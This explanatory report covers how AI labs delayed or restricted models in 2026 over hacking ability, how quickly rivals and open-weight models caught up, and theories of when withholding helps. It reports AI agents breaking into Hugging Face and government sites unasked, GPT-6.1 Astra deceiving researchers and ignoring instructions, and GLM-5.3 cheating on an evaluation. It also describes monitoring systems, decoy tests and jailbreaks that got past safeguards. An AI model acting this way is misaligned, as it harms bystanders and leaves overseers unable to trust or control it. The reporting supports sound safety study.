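The restriction lasted 19 days. The government lifted it after working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 gradually. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations first, and that Anthropic said it would coordinate with officials before restoring it to the other Glasswing partners.

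### Models that exceeded their instructions

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skill, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company.

Anthropic disclosed two incidents of its own late that month. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had already restricted Mythos 5 to vetted users to prevent misuse, but this did not limit what the model might do by itself.

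Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual job.

The company also stopped outsiders from testing the hacking ability of its unreleased models. It briefly paused its own tests too, and by the end of August it had resumed them but had not said when the outside tests would restart, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. The pause made sense because a hacking test is a likely place for a model to break out, but it also meant that fewer independent experts could check what the next models could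 do.

### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It had concluded this the night before. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if, without human help, it can find flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and build working zero-day exploits for them. A model is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

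The next level down, High, already includes some models that can build working zero-day exploits. To be rated Critical, a model has to defeat more of the best-protected systems or work more independently. The definition gives no number for "many" systems, so experts have to use their judgment.

By 1 September OpenAI had resolved its earlier doubts and concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for flaws that are already public. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system,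 where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working exploits.

This is far better evidence than OpenAI had for its warning about GPT-2, when it could not say how much cheaper the model would make a propaganda campaign. But a Critical model cannot break into everything. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Astra did not get past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

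### What OpenAI paused, and what it cost

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached Critical until it had worked out further safeguards, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the commitment more mildly, as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place.

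OpenAI's response was closer to the milder version. On 7 August it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Staff had to run Astra in isolated environments with limited access to networks and tools. OpenAI also strengthened the protection of the model's weights.

A wider slowdown had begun before the finding about Astra. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its research models from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. The largest such run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still waiting on 1 September.

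OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of the reason. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names both the incident and the early results from Astra, and both probably contributed. Misuse by customers could not have been the main reason for pausing training, because customers did not have these models yet.

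OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models in training. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

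This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing OpenAI uses to run a model. The company also reported "great cost and delays" from rebuilding its research systems. It said it was moving safety research to the new systems first, which suggests that some of that research had been delayed too.

### How OpenAI released Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It considered the two fears separately and tested a different set of safeguards for each.

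To reduce misuse, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used classifiers, looked for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky.

OpenAI built a test for unauthorised action based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and surrounded them with off-limits decoy systems. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so the result is evidence about Astra's own behaviour. However, the test is narrow, and OpenAI designed it around a failure it already knew about. Models may break the rules in real work in ways that nobody has tested.

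OpenAI therefore also monitors Astra after release, with a system that stops actions that look unauthorised. The company warned that the system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. People using ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

The release began on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI's first warning. At first only businesses could use the model, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. Only a small group of testers initially got Astra's advanced hacking functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to other defenders through a trusted-access programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause these defenders more trouble at launch than it ultimately wanted.

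OpenAI ended the delay because it believed it had made Astra safe enough, whereas it had released GPT-2 partly because others could already build something similar. It wrote down the condition years before it had a model to apply it to, which makes the decision easier to check than its 2019 decision on GPT-2. But OpenAI itself set the condition, ran most of the published tests and decided that Astra had passed.

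### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after calling Astra its most aligned model to date, OpenAI said it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new version was more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI was not satisfied with how it balanced persistence against avoiding unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

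A persistent model is more useful for long jobs because it can solve problems without stopping to ask for help, but it may also try to get around security rules that block its progress. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Astra had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and done things outside its assigned tasks. This behavior did not require a malicious user, so limiting Astra to trusted customers would not have been enough to prevent it.

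NPR calls the decision a delay, while Gangwar describes the October launch as cancelled. Customers instead received a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was available by mid-November.

OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

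The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to dismiss as publicity. The Wall Street Journal first reported it the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when most companies would rather have a new product to show. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the report, amid growing political pressure on the industry. That pressure may have made OpenAI more cautious, but it does not mean OpenAI invented the problem.

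### GPT-6 Cyber and tiers of access

By the autumn of 2026, the leading American developers were all giving vetted defenders special access to the models that were best at hacking. In September, Google offered its Gemini 4 Argon model to these defenders first. In October, Anthropic made Project Glasswing part of a larger programme with three levels of access.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained further for authorised security research. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ in their safeguards, but because of this extra training, removing Astra's safeguards would not turn it into GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical. It said the new model beat Astra on most hacking tasks, although the security company Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks.

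At first, only a select group of customers in Daybreak Red could use it. Daybreak Red is the part of OpenAI's programme for people paid to test systems by attacking them. By default, their API requests also had to come from approved networks, so a stolen password alone would not normally be enough to get in.

OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Cyber to everyone in Daybreak Red over the following weeks. Meanwhile, it gave them all the previous model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also extended Daybreak Blue, which provides access to Astra, to more organisations and to individual researchers. This resembles the staged release of GPT-2, except that OpenAI can still withdraw these models.

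The model was clearly useful for defence. In an early trial on the Firefox browser, it found 81 unknown flaws that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated as highly severe. Mozilla has fixed many of them. Its rating gives a better idea of the model's ability than OpenAI's scores alone, because Mozilla is the organisation that has to repair the flaws.

Vetting was mainly a defence against misuse, but OpenAI had also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher was allowed to attack. Riley describes a test much like the one for Astra, with tempting but forbidden systems nearby. Without any safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked those systems in 0.07% of the graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no such attacks.

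Even a rate of 0.07% would matter if customers ran the model often enough, since a single violation could involve breaking into a bystander's system. But the test was designed to make violations tempting, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed several delays in one essay. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by six weeks, from November to January. A separate pause in releases has no fixed end. News reports sometimes confused the delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents the six-week delay as a postponed release.

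Anthropic withheld models in the usual sense when it paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" required for more capable models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause. Fable 5 had relied on such classifiers since June, but Anthropic apparently decided that safeguards adequate for one model might not be enough for the next.

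Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring and controls. The restriction addressed unauthorised action, which can happen inside the company before customers have access.

The pretraining delay, by contrast, held back a model that did not exist yet. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to protect its models' weights better and to improve alignment. Protecting the weights keeps thieves from getting a copy to misuse, and better alignment makes a model less likely to take unauthorised action. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. Customers could still use its existing models.

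Amodei said no incident or specific threat had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also estimated that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

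Anthropic's research was moving so quickly that the delay could hold up more progress than its length suggests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work would have taken about twelve weeks in 2025. But Anthropic did not lose all this progress, since its staff could prepare for the next training run during the delay. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the essay, and their price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

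Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei described the wait as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

As with GPT-2, part of the purpose was to set an example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that one company's good practice can spread because rivals compete for the same staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in that practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

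Amodei does not expect voluntary action to be enough. He wants laws that would stop companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety also improved. He prefers this to limiting the computing power used for AI research because it would reward companies for making their models safer. Such a law would take the final decision on releases away from developers, who still make it in most cases.

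In early December, both of Anthropic's pauses were still in force. The company has said it will delay pretraining again if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. It has given no date for the next general release.

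## Tests of how fast other models caught up in cyber capability

Hacking ability is easier to compare than how convincingly a model writes, which was the question with GPT-2, because a model either breaks into a computer or fails to. Several organisations have put withheld models and their rivals through the same hacking tests. By these tests, other developers took between about three weeks and five months or more to catch up with Claude Mythos Preview. The range is wide because Anthropic had more than one version of the model, and because some rivals had safeguards and others did not.

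### How the AI Security Institute tests models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. One of its two methods uses narrow tasks, which are capture-the-flag exercises that test particular skills, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts these tasks into four levels of difficulty.

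| Level | Who could typically solve the task | Tasks in AISI's July 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical job who knows little about security | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years in security | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years in security | 8 |

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. It has to complete 32 steps, in which it explores the network, steals passwords, moves from machine to machine and finally copies a protected database. AISI thinks the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The later steps require more specialist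 knowledge and longer sequences of actions, as TechInformed points out, so a model that stops at step 16 has probably done much less than half the work. A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an attack on an industrial control system.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than many real networks. Its designers deliberately left a route through it, nobody is defending it, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. On the other hand, AISI limits how much a model can read and write during a test, to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per narrow task in some comparisons and 100 million per attempt on a range. The limits make results comparable over time, but the results understate what a patient attacker could do, because the best models are still improving when they reach 100 million tokens.

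### GPT-5.5 and the two versions of Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well as Mythos Preview. It succeeded on 71.4% of attempts at expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. These differences are too small to rank the two models. A model with a 30% chance of finishing the range on each attempt would still finish it two or fewer times in ten attempts 38% of the time. In April, AISI had also reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks. That is 4.4 points above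 the later score, a larger gap than the 2.8 points between the two models.

Willison (2026) noted on 30 April 2026 that GPT-5.5 was generally available. If GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, the catch-up time was at most 23 days by both the skill test and the access test.

GPT-5.5 had safeguards, however, so its release did not give everyone unrestricted use of its hacking capabilities. AISI's researchers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had given them to try. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. An amateur would still have serious difficulty repeating six hours of specialist work, at least until someone published the method.

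The Decoder concluded that Anthropic might not have needed to be so cautious, and mentioned suspicions that the real reason it restricted Mythos Preview was a shortage of computing power. The test results do not establish Anthropic's motive. They also do not show that the restriction was pointless, since Anthropic had to decide before anyone could use GPT-5.5.

The comparison also used an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. In the same report, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than before.

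In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI examined the discrepancy and reported that the version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was the stronger one. People who thought GPT-5.5 was equally good were therefore often right about the early checkpoint, but not about the model Anthropic was withholding from the public.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. These estimates are rough, with overlapping 90% confidence intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. But many of the older tests had become too easy to show a difference between the two models, and Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 on newer, harder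 ones.

If a rival has to match the April version, GPT-5.5 does not count and the catch-up time is longer. On 23 June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, outperformed the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. That would put the catch-up time at no more than 77 days by the skill test.

A model's lead also depends on whether the test gives each model the same number of tokens or the same amount of money. The security company XBOW found Mythos Preview unusually precise for the number of tokens it used. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart in which Mythos Preview found about 11 flaws for each one it missed (roughly 92% of the flaws), and GPT-5.5 found about 7.5 (roughly 88%). XBOW added that giving GPT-5.5 more time often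 produced equal or better results for less money. A cheaper model may be an adequate substitute for a buyer who can wait, even if it scores lower on a test with a fixed token budget.

### Whether small models could already find the same flaws

AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools, went further, saying that small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The security expert Bruce Schneier publicised the analysis in May. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, described a smaller, cheaper model as "just as good", though it needed more instructions and supporting software to guide its work. If he was right, the public already had an important part of what Anthropic was withholding.

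One objection is that recognising a flaw is easier than finding it. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a dangerous flaw. A small model might spot the flaw when shown the right function, but also wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones. Run on the whole program, it would raise about 500 false alarms along with the one real flaw. A fair comparison would give both models the entire program, or at least include plenty of sound code, and count the false alarms. It would also account for the expert's guidance, since one fear about Mythos Preview was that attackers would no longer need that expertise.

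The objection weakens if software can supply the guidance. A program can divide code into pieces, send each piece to a cheap model and check the answers automatically. Epoch AI notes that finding flaws is often well suited to running many searches in parallel. According to Axios, AISLE said in June that its automated system was outperforming Mythos in several tests. AISLE was promoting its own product, and an amateur could not easily assemble a specialist company's system, but the claim is plausible for finding flaws.

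Independent evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. Several AI tools had examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data, before Mythos Preview did. Mythos Preview found only one new flaw, of low severity, and reported four others that were not real vulnerabilities. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools at finding problems.

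The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 other organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so some of the increase may have come from people searching more. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

Mythos Preview's advantage was clearer once it had found a flaw. It raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could try to build an exploit and see whether it worked. It was also better at judging which flaws were serious, and much better at turning a flaw into an attack. AISLE's evidence about small models therefore applies to only part of what Anthropic feared.

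### How far behind open-weight models were

The delay before an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview is more relevant to misuse, because no developer can cut off an open-weight model's users. To measure how far open models trail, AISI finds an earlier closed model that did about as well as a new open one and counts the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI put GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

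DeepSeek V4-Pro did well only on the shorter tasks, where it matched a model from five months earlier. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it came out. AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. A model may also get stuck on a range because it cannot keep track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

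The gap in skill that these lags imply depends on how fast models were improving. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months would mean that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones could. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, so the gap in skill was probably larger by June.

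The open models were cheaper, however. AISI estimated that one attempt at The Last Ones using the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could try about 70 times with DeepSeek for the price of one attempt with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it lacks a skill the attack requires.

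GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from before Mythos Preview. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the recent jump in ability.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, got closer to Mythos Preview but did not match it. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

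| Model | Who could use it | Average steps out of 32 | Full runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | Withheld from the public | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Approved partners | Not reported | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone, with safeguards | About 22 | 2 or 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, with open weights | 11 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, with open weights | 17 | 1 |

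The difference was starker on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the last stage. The best closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

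Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported similar results. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's long attack scenarios, on which every model with published results had scored zero at the end of 2025. But it could not complete any of Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve finding and proving new flaws in real software.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and meanwhile gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai made the model by further training the same base model it had used for GLM-5.2, including on hacking tasks. The company says in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploitation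 and that this ability developed faster than expected. An open-weight developer could thus make a large gain in about two months without training a new base model.

Anthropic itself claimed that GLM-5.3 had caught up. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. If they are right, the catch-up time by the safeguards test was just under five months, from 7 April to late August. After GPT-3, a comparable open-weight model took more than two years to appear.

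Other measurements suggest that GLM-5.3 was still behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that puts it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, more than Anthropic's Fable 5, but Epoch AI considers that test too easy to distinguish between the best models. The test mostly involves crashing a program using a description of a known flaw.

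The two assessments may be compatible, because Anthropic described a kind of attack that GLM-5.3 could carry out, while the index compares how often models succeed across many tests. Anthropic also had reasons to emphasise the threat, since GLM-5.3 competes with its products and the spread of such models supports its argument for having given defenders a head start. GLM-5.3 probably gave attackers some of the abilities Anthropic withheld in April, but the published scores do not show that any open-weight model has fully matched Mythos Preview.

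### From test scores to real attacks

The best evidence about GLM-5.3 comes from an experiment on real software. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, it often publishes the corrected code before users receive the update. During this "patch gap", an attacker can work out the flaw from the correction and attack people who still have the old version. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3's ability to do this on the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version came out.

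GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six. It built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours. The flaw that Mozilla had already corrected was not enough to attack the most recent versions, so GLM-5.3 combined it with an unpublished one. The researchers reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards intervened.

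The same approach failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 trying. One therefore can't tell from a high average score which programs a model can break into. The researchers had also spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy to attack. A criminal might spend less, but would also have to get people to visit the page. Ament and colleagues thought Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

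Simulated networks are also becoming more realistic. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described one with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. The test weakens the argument that AI hacking works only on badly protected networks. It also suggests that models with similar scores on an easy network could perform very differently on a harder one.

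Scores can also mislead when a model cheats, because they become a poor measure of the skill being tested. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks in Irregular's tests but broke its instructions to get correct answers in a separate evaluation. Breaking rules would not necessarily make a model less useful to a criminal, but a shortcut that works in a test may not exist on a real network.

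Small numbers of attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. Kimi K3's one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. Even a 10% rate could be useful to a criminal, who would have a 90% chance of getting through at least one of 22 networks as weak as The Last Ones. On a defended network, however, each failed attempt might alert the staff, who could block the attacker before the next one.

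None of these tests measures how many people will use a model to attack others. On 11 June, Epoch AI reported that some sceptics had pointed to the absence of a cyber catastrophe since GPT-5.5's release. This is mildly reassuring about GPT-5.5, though the model had been available for only about six weeks. It is only weak evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone without safeguards, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and was weaker than the April version of Mythos Preview.

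## When a delay helps, and whether cyber capability is different

Holding back a model that is a few weeks or months ahead of its rivals is worthwhile only if defenders can do more in that time than they could have if everyone had received the model at once. Researchers have studied this question since OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and their theories apply differently to hacking than to generated text and cloned voices.

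### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for judging whether publishing research reduces misuse or adds to it. Publication helps attackers only if they would not have got the knowledge some other way and are able to use it. It therefore gives the most help to people skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what a developer publishes. An original idea mainly helps strong research groups, code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

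Defenders gain if publication tells them something new, enough of them work on the problem, and they can find and spread a good remedy. Remedies are much easier in some fields than in others. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone protect a city.

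Shevlane and Dafoe wrote the paper because AI researchers were borrowing habits from computer security, where people usually publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them. OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Critics of the staged release also drew on computer security. Gokaslan, who rebuilt GPT-2, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first said that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. He later said that they were, and gave the danger as a reason to publish them.

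Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the comparison fails because text generators and cloned voices exploit social habits, which no software patch can fix. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People have good reasons to recognise each other by voice, and they would lose something useful if they stopped. Detectors help only partly. When the makers of the text generator Grover removed every article that their detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

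Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They deliberately left out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion alone does not justify withholding a model.

The main reason for their pessimism seems not to apply to a hacking model, because it attacks software, which defenders can patch. But releasing such a model also differs from disclosing a flaw. After a disclosure, the software maker knows exactly what to repair, whereas attackers can use a model to find unlisted flaws, and defenders have to search their own programs to learn what needs repair. Defenders would benefit from being able to search first. OpenAI could not offer the public as much when it withheld GPT-2.

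### Adaptation buffers

Withholding cannot keep a capability scarce forever, because later developers can reproduce it more cheaply. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), distinguishes between restricting the most advanced models at any given time and restricting a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack a power grid. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so few groups can build them. A fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach, and one that first required a world-class computing cluster often needs only a good gaming computer within a couple of years.

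To illustrate the problem, Toner imagines a world in which bombs need less and less uranium. At first, officials could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner argues that permanent limits on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, protecting weights and improving safeguards.

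Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the period when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI but those actors cannot do it yet. For hacking, her suggestions include helping the operators of critical infrastructure change their practices, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had made the related argument that adaptation should complement controls on what AI can do.

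Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping a model private, which postpones the date when everyone has its abilities, or by forecasting those abilities early, which gives defenders more time before that date. OpenAI was already planning for highly capable hacking models in late 2025, so the buffer for AI hacking began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though a hospital that first heard of the danger in April 2026 had less time to prepare.

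Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail. The buffer may be too short, infrastructure operators may be unable to change quickly, and a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse, so it offers little reassurance about models that break into systems without being asked, which was the main fear behind some of the delays in 2026.

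### How one developer can undo the restraint of many

The length of the buffer depends on the developer least willing to wait. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why that developer's judgment is likely to be wrong even if everyone means well. Suppose several groups can each release something, and each independently estimates whether the release would do good. If it would do harm, any group that goes ahead has overestimated its value.

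In their model, the true value of the release is −1, and each group's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single group has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release to be good. The chance that at least one group makes this mistake is about 50% with four groups (1 − 0.84⁴) and about 82% with ten. This can happen even if no group is selfish or generally too optimistic.

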